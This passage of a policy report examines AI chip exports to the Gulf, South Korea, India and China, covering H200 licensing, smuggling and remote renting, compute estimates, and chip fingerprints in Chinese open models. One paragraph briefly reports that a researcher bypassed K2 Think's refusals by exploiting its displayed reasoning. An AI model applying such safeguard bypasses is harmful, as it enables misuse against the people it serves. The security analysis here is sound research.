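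Humain's own models are modest. Its Arabic chatbot, Humain Chat, runs on ALLaM, a family of models that the Saudi data authority started. The Saudi model trained with the most compute is Aramco's Metabrain, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Aramco trained it before the 2025 deals.

### South Korea and India

South Korea has a stronger base of engineers and less need for foreign tenants. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips over several years to the government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Samsung and Hyundai want many of theirs for designing and running factories, cars and robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five notable Korean models in 2025, which puts the country third after the United States with 50 and China with 30. LG's research laboratory made four of the models on the index's list.

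One of the largest Korean models is SK Telecom's A.X K1, from around the start of 2026. It has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token, and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom published the weights, which the government's programme for national models encourages. The Diffusion Rule would not have slowed this, because South Korea was one of the 18 allies with no cap on chip exports to them.

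India's government has gathered a pool of about 38,000 chips, which private data centres own and local developers rent at a subsidised price. It lent one start-up, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months. Those chips could do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran continuously for that time, a little more than was used to train GPT-4. The open model that Sarvam released in 2026 has 105 billion parameters but uses about a tenth of them for each token, so training it took a small fraction of that compute. Google and Microsoft have each announced investments of more than $10 billion in India, and they will probably own much of the country's future computing capacity.

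The table compares these models with xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also includes GLM-5 for reference.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 3.8 × 10^24 | 130 times as much |
| K2-V2 | UAE | 5 × 10^24 | 100 times as much |
| Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 | 45 times as much |
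| A.X K1 | South Korea | 2 × 10^24 | 250 times as much |
| GLM-5 | China | 6.8 × 10^24 | 70 times as much |

GLM-5 was trained with less compute than Metabrain, yet its successor, GLM-5.3, became a strong hacking model, while Metabrain has attracted no comparable concern. Data, training methods and practice on cyber tasks explain most of that difference, and none of these come with imported chips.

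### Counting the developers

OpenAI was the first developer to pass 10^25 FLOP, with GPT-4 in March 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above that level, and they came from 12 developers in four countries:

- United States: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- China: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei
- France: Mistral
- Saudi Arabia: Aramco

The number of developers grew quickly, from one to 12 in 27 months, but only two of the 12 were outside the United States and China. Huawei trained its model on its own chips. Inflection had already stopped competing, since Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. The list is also somewhat uncertain, because many of the estimates are inferred from test scores and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models.

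The figures for 2026 count models instead of developers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Kumar and Manning (2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, three to nine times the June 2025 count. Many of these will come from companies already on the list.

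Computing power shows no sign of spreading to new countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that the United States and China still account for nearly all the computing power used in frontier training runs, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Exports grew in that period, but the big American buyers' holdings grew faster.

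10^25 FLOP is a poor threshold for judging misuse risk. The list includes video generators such as Sora but leaves out DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer in mid-2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from mid-2025 with less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about what A.X K1 used. A list of organisations able to train at that lower level would be much longer, and nobody keeps a reliable one.

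### What a new developer needs besides chips

Skilled engineers are probably the scarcest input for the Gulf states. Falcon and DeepSeek's V3 used similar amounts of compute, and much of the performance gap between them came from what DeepSeek's staff had learned in earlier experiments. Engineers can move, though, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. The Gulf states can afford to hire some engineers from abroad, and Humain has also arranged to develop models with Mistral.

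Good data can replace a lot of hardware. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open American model that did about as well as Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. OLMo did this well because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training text.

Money limits these buyers too, though less than it limits most countries. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. Humain announced loans this autumn totaling $667 million, more than half of which is for substations and grid connections.

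Cheap energy is one of the Gulf's main attractions, but electricity could still become a constraint. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's present demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Data centres in the region have also come under attack during the war with Iran. Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The UAE has since decided to replace its single campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

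### Safeguards on the models and conditions on the chips

G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024. G42 later published a framework in which it promises to test for biological and cyber capabilities and to apply stricter protection to models that pass certain thresholds. This is more than many developers commit to in writing.

K2 Think's makers reported that it refused openly dangerous requests fairly well but did worse on cybersecurity and at resisting jailbreaks. A researcher at the security firm Adversa AI got around its refusals within hours of the launch by using the reasoning it displayed to users. The university that developed it also published its weights. Humain promotes its chatbot mainly for its Arabic and its respect for Islamic culture, which have little to do with whether it would help someone grow a pathogen. None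 of these models is known to have a dangerous capability that better open models lack, so publishing them has probably added little risk so far.

The American conditions on the chips address a different danger, that China will get access to them. The Commerce Department requires "rigorous security and reporting" from G42 and Humain but has not published the details, and the Washington think tank MEI wants them published. Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that G42's chief executive told Bloomberg the company already had measures against diversion and unauthorised remote access. A November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. As far as the public terms show, G42 could comply with all these conditions and still train a model that is good at hacking and put it on the internet.

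### Is it better to sell?

Egan argues for selling partners enough chips for everything below the frontier, while the United States and its closest allies keep the largest training clusters. Like the White House, she wants buyers to build on American technology, and she thinks Washington would then have more say over how they use it. She would also give partners better access to finished AI applications, so that they feel less need to train their own frontier models. If that works, selling chips could reduce the number of new developers.

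Buyers have a clear reason to want their own models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. It restored the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with America's ability to deny access to GPS, which led even its European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo. They doubt that most countries can afford to train frontier models, and recommend instead that such countries secure the means to run models at home, keep open models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours.

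Following that advice requires chips, but for inference rather than training. It also has a defensive purpose, because a country attacked by hackers using AI needs strong models to find and fix its own security flaws. Security companies reported that AI had cut some investigations from hours to minutes. A hospital in Riyadh or Seoul benefits from these defenses even if no one in the country ever trains a large model.

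The same chips can run existing models or train new ones, and a buyer may change its mind about how to use them. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was "not hedging" and had chosen American technology. A later government could decide otherwise, and even if the United States then stopped selling to it, the chips it already had could still train a model as dangerous as today's. Egan herself warns that undemocratic states with money, energy and few planning rules could overtake the United States in computing power if the deals lack safeguards.

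Theft is a more immediate risk. When OpenAI or xAI serves customers from data centers in the Gulf, it may have to keep copies of its weights there, and each additional site gives spies and dishonest staff another chance to steal them. A thief would get a better model than any Gulf developer has trained. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites protects it from missiles but gives guards and inspectors more places to cover.

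American operators reduce some of these risks because they control who uses their chips and can leave if relations worsen. Local companies own fewer chips, but those chips matter more for the misuse argument. A licence for them could require the owner to test its strongest models for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights of any found to have them. The UAE might accept this condition in exchange for faster deliveries, though it could fairly ask why American companies are still free to publish their models' weights.

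## The sale of H200 chips to China

China has most of what the Gulf states lack, including experienced engineers and several developers close to the frontier. Its companies mainly complain that they cannot get enough chips. If chip exports lead to dangerous models anywhere, large legal sales to China should. In December 2025 the United States agreed to allow such sales of Nvidia's H200, but a year later only a small share of the chips had reached mainland data centres, mostly because the Chinese government kept them out.

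### From the H20 to the H200

The first dispute was about the H20, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. It trains models slowly but runs them about 20 percent faster than an H100. By spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted to stop the shipments. In April, the government told Nvidia that exporting H20s would break restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Three months later, the government let Nvidia resume exports (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

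The administration also planned to take 15 percent of the revenue. In late August, Nvidia was still waiting for a regulation and had booked no H20 sales to China that quarter (Fortune, 2025). By then Beijing had turned against the chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and officials later banned H20 imports. H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call.

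President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*). The H200 has about six times the H20's processing power. It does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

### The conditions of January 2026

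The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The rule excludes military users, and buyers must screen their own customers so that nobody on a blacklist rents the chips.

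*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* quotes a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. That would put the cap for China near 1 million, or 20 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Poland. The cap applies only to the H200 and rises with American sales, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much AI training China can do.

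The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to first bring them to the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent import duty. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes how the duty relates to the policy.

These conditions, like the public terms of the Gulf deals, do not cover what a buyer's models can do or whether the buyer publishes their weights.

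### How many chips arrived

In November 2026 Congress published the licensing records. Nvidia and AMD together asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which wanted roughly 950,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to China's military, though only Tencent was formally on it when the bureau approved the sales.

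The approved chips were slow to arrive. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that none had been delivered and that buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through American territory on the way to China. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

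Over the summer, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. China's planning agency approves every purchase individually, and Tom's Hardware reports that most of the chips the US allows each company to buy must stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

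| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers requested | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Washington approved | about 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | CNA |
| Entered the mainland under Beijing's approvals | about 10,000 for each of several companies | CNA |

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, including other chips of the H200's generation, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out. Eastland and Ford's revenue shares imply that the previous quarter added at most about $1.1 billion. Divided among 600,000 chips, the combined $3.5 billion comes to under $6,000 each, while grey-market servers had cost about $37,000 per chip a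 year earlier. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without giving a reason. China had largely refused delivery before that, according to the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Mainland China had probably accepted tens of thousands of licensed H200s by December 2026.

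### What the chips could train

An H200 does at most 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. If 100,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they do

10^5 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This assumes that one company owns all the chips, links them well enough to work as a single cluster, and uses them for nothing else. Companies divide their chips between customers, experiments and training. But a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did, can get more computation out of each chip. The table compares four fleets with the largest Chinese training runs so far (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) and with xAI's Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

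| H200s | FLOP in 100 days | Time to match largest Chinese run | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one company's delivery) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 59 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 6 days | 5 months |
| 150,000 (Tencent's licence) | 5.1 × 10^26 | 4 days | 14 weeks |
| 600,000 (Hong Kong stock) | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1 day | 24 days |

Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and nobody has published comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would now use roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eleven times what 100,000 H200s can do in 100 days. A company with that many chips would be far ahead of today's Chinese developers but still well behind the frontier.

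Z.ai built a strong hacking model without a large sale of H200 chips to China, and ByteDance's 10,000 chips could repeat the main training run of that model's predecessor, GLM-5, in 20 days. A large sale would let more companies build models like Z.ai's and develop more dangerous ones sooner.

### Why chips for running models also help train them

The government allowed H20 sales partly because it regarded running a model as less sensitive than training one. The Institute for Progress argues that this distinction no longer holds, because developers now run models to improve them.

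In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks which attempts worked, and the developer adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The task might be to take control of a test program. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the chip time. On the assumptions of the earlier tables, a chip writes a token with 2 FLOP per parameter at 4 percent of its maximum speed, and learns from it with 6 FLOP per parameter at 40 percent. The ratio of chip time is

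2 / 0.04 : 6 / 0.4 = 50 : 15

so writing takes about three-quarters of the time even if the model learns from every attempt. The slow part is fetching the weights from memory, which is why an H20 with weak arithmetic and fast memory is still valuable.

Developers also use inference to produce synthetic training data. A strong model writes solutions to thousands of problems, a filter removes the wrong ones, and the developer trains a model on the rest. A licence that permitted inference but not training would therefore be very hard to enforce, because from outside, a chip generating practice attacks to train a model looks much like one generating answers for customers.

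Beijing reportedly wants its companies to save Nvidia chips for training and use Chinese ones for inference. If Chinese chips can run the inference that generates a model's practice attempts during training, denying China H200s slows only part of the process that made GLM-5.3 good at hacking.

### What China can make itself

The effect of an American refusal to sell H200s depends on what Chinese companies can use instead. Their main domestic supplier is Huawei. Using the high end of public estimates, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and a million in 2026. Even if it made twice as many, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

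Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, and Huawei does not plan a chip that beats the H200 until late 2027. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, wrote in 2026 that the newer Ascend 950PR still trailed the H100, which came out in 2022. American rules keep Huawei from using TSMC's factories, and its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the equipment to make chips as advanced as TSMC's in large numbers.

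According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000, and that Huawei could make about 750,000 that year. If each has 60 percent of the performance of an H100, that capacity equals 450,000 H100s a year, and the 879,000 chips that Washington approved equal roughly two years of it. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek had also tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei's hardware before going back to Nvidia's.

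In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so that is not the obstacle.

By McGuire's count, the largest data centre a year earlier had the computing power of about 275,000 H200s. Colossus 2 is presumably bigger, so the Huawei site, with seven percent of its computing power, should equal at least 19,000 H200s. If developers can get Huawei's chips to work together reliably, that is enough, on the earlier assumptions, for 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, three times the largest Chinese training run so far.

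Chinese companies can also legally buy weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion.

### How much delay a refusal buys

Just before Trump allowed H200 sales to China, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that without sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

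Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December 2026, compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers, and the American lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027. In its strict scenario, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and stops smuggling and unregulated renting, and the lead reaches twelvefold. By 2030 the lead is three- to fivefold in the transactional scenario and five- to seventeenfold in the strict one, depending mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows.

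These ratios describe national rivalry. The delay formula gives a rough idea of what they mean for misuse. Suppose the compute for a Chinese developer's largest run shrinks in proportion to the national total. Moving from a sevenfold to a twelvefold American lead then delays that developer's arrival at a fixed capability by

ln(12 / 7) / ln g

which is six months if the compute needed falls threefold a year (g = 3), and three months if it falls tenfold. If Chinese production grows slowly, the difference between the scenarios in 2030 is worth six to thirteen months. The H200 licences account for only part of either figure, because the strict scenario includes the other measures too.

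Even this may overstate the effect, because a company that runs short of chips can protect its most important training run and cut back on serving customers instead. The ratios also don't measure whether a developer tests its models or publishes them, and Chinese companies could still publish theirs despite a twelvefold American lead.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that refusing to sell chips to China hurts the United States. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Chinese programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and anyone who changes chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code. Most will not switch if they can keep buying Nvidia's chips. Otherwise they have to make Huawei's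 system work, which gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve it. Huang repeated this point this month in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Huang goes further in HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*, saying that the restrictions spurred Chinese innovation and that it was clearly wrong to believe China could not make AI chips. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the argument does not depend on that. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, likewise wanted the world to build on American technology. Officials who favoured the H200 decision were reportedly thinking of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips to compensate for each chip's weakness (Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security,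 said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that the administration also defended the policy as "strategic obsolescence", in which America sells older chips and keeps the best. The Institute for Progress calculated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by buying more H200s, at about 50 percent extra cost. By the delay formula, that extra cost corresponds to a delay of two to four months. The extra cost has probably grown since, because Nvidia's newest chips are now two generations ahead of the H200.

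Opponents of the sales, including Amodei, see chips as the one input Washington can still withhold. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the American advantage. The Institute for Progress rejects the claim that the sales would displace Huawei's own. Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so every imported chip adds to China's supply, and Beijing can guarantee customers for Huawei by ordering companies to buy from it.

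Events in 2026 went against both camps. McGuire had called Beijing's refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and the Institute for Progress expected large purchases of the H200. Beijing then restricted the H200 too, even though Chinese companies wanted it so much that its grey-market price tripled. But Huang's plan requires Beijing to accept dependence, and it evidently will not. In January, Sacks was already complaining that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huang's best reply is that three years of bans taught Beijing this caution. That may well be true, but resuming sales does not remove the caution.

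The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* adds that the shortage pushed Chinese companies towards methods that need less hardware. This matters for misuse because DeepSeek and others publish such methods. If denying China chips makes training cheaper for everybody, it raises g and shortens every later delay. The effect is probably modest, since American companies also look hard for savings without a comparable shortage.

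The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that selling China millions of H200s would upend the AI race, but that selling them slowly and using each shipment as leverage would have far less dramatic effects. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the best that China makes itself, so that America keeps a fixed advantage. This limits how much exports help China, but the limit loosens automatically as Huawei's chips improve, whether or not Chinese models have become safer.

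### Whether computing power still decides

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chip controls can be enforced and whether limiting chips limits AI progress. Smugglers work through third countries, and demand is so high that they keep finding buyers. Developers also improve models through better algorithms and designs. According to the paper, DeepSeek succeeded without the most advanced chips through careful use of memory and synthetic data.

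The smuggling is real; Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he believed it was happening. But the argument about methods is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek still used thousands of American chips, producing synthetic data takes a lot of inference, and companies with more chips can use the better methods too.

Chatham House would keep chip controls and add limits on large training runs, on what users may ask models to do, and on who can access advanced systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all of these than chip controls alone. This is a sensible direction for preventing misuse, although restrictions on users cannot be enforced on open-weight models.

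### When the buyer is a state

Most versions of the misuse argument depend on a dangerous model leaking or spreading from its developer to someone more likely to misuse it. A government that wants to attack power stations can skip that step. It can order a company to help or download an open model, and it will switch off any safeguards that get in the way. The January rule's ban on military users offers little protection, because an army can use a model without owning the chips that trained it.

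Even after a model is trained, the number of chips a state has limits how many attacks it can run at once. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H200s running a model with 100 billion parameters generate about 2 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 copies to search for software flaws at 50 tokens a second each. A small group with one server could run about 30 copies.

A government can also put its own projects first, so if chips are scarce, the army and intelligence services will get them before shopping sites do. Some military uses need very few chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* relays a CNBC report that 16 older Nvidia chips were used to train an image-analysis model for a Chinese satellite company, whose technology CNBC linked to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Refusing to sell H200s would therefore do more to limit a very large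 hacking campaign than to keep a state from having the capability.

### Denial and cooperation on safety

The Chinese government might misuse a model, but it also decides whether Chinese companies may publish theirs, so antagonising it could make it harder to limit the spread of dangerous models. After an American rule restricted Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad in November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. That response probably makes joint inspections or shared safety tests less likely.

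Amodei argues the opposite. He wants developers to slow down at the frontier, but according to Rhodium, he thinks the United States can safely do so only if China slows too. Chip controls would make an American slowdown less risky even without an agreement with Beijing. Beijing has also acted on misuse while the controls were in force. Its draft rule of October 2026 would require licences to export the most capable models. This suggests that China will take some precautions for its own reasons, but doesn't show that China would take part in a joint scheme.

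The US government could have made H200 sales to China subject to the same testing and publication conditions that would suit Gulf buyers. Instead it asked for a quarter of the money from the sales, and the Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that Trump had won anything from China in return. Chinese companies might well have accepted safety conditions, given how much they now pay for chips on the grey market. Beijing would have been harder to persuade, since it turned away most of the chips even without such conditions.

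## Rented and smuggled chips, and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that the US government never licensed for sale to China. Smugglers bring some into the country, and Chinese companies rent others that stay in places like Malaysia and Thailand. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tried to stop both practices with a rule that restricts large Chinese customers but hardly affects small Chinese customers or developers in most other countries.

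### How a chip comes to serve another country

Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies before anyone trains a model on them. A manufacturer such as Dell builds them into servers. A data-centre company buys the servers and may resell them or rent out their computing power. Each seller knows its own customer but often doesn't know who that customer sells or rents to.

Smugglers use false paperwork and obscure intermediaries. According to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), Malaysian customs officers at the airport intercepted 72 servers worth $13 million in June 2026. The servers had been declared as computer components and were bound for another Asian country. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in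 about six months. The chips were hidden inside much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips fill only seven servers, too few to train a frontier model but plenty to alter an existing one.

Renting does not require moving any chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fit on a single drive. The location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could expose smuggled chips, but neither those checks nor a physical count would detect this kind of renting, because the chips stay where the seller sent them.

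Only the data-centre operator is well placed to notice such a customer, and it has little commercial reason to ask who is behind a company that pays on time.

### How many chips reached China

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is a little over a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

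Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

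The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones. They put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, which would use less than half of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources, which outsiders cannot check. Nanos and colleagues also think that the largest flow goes through the United States, but some of it may be legal, because the H200s that the US government has licensed for China take that route too.

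Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a separate analysis of trade records from China and Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the grey-market price of about $37,000 per chip, the difference would pay for some 86,000 chips.

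| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 50 shipments traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million |
| CNAS | Stock implied by online listings, December 2024 | about 100,000 H100s |
| Epoch AI | Documented cases through 2025 | nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Estimated total through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted chips in China by late 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts |

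The second row is based on listings from CNAS (2025), which found 132 advertisements on three Chinese marketplaces and called its own data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same servers.

These estimates differ a lot, but the risk of misuse depends less on the total than on how many chips one developer can gather. One percent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could do the computation used to train GPT-4 in about three months.

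### Traces of Blackwell chips in open models

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, reported signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six open-weight Chinese models. The US government does not license these chips for China. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. A chip divides this job among its processing units, and the number of units determines where each value goes. If 48 units share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 processing units, while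 Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduced these values. He then ran the recovered settings on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced none of V4-Flash's preserved rows, but it did reproduce those of the older DeepSeek-V3. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

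An AMD chip with half its units switched off can produce the same layout. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash using small differences in how the two companies' chips do arithmetic. He considers it very unlikely for the other five models, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in that odd way.

This is strong evidence that someone created the models' starting weights on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that the developers trained the models on those chips, since a developer can move weights to other hardware. The findings do not show whether anyone broke the law, and they "do not establish where the chips were located", as DePue's group put it in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The six models do not represent six separate training runs, because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro on Kimi K3. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios,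 the White House's science policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

The list includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, two of the open models whose safeguards did little to stop government testers. If their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, restricted American hardware has already helped produce models that attackers can download.

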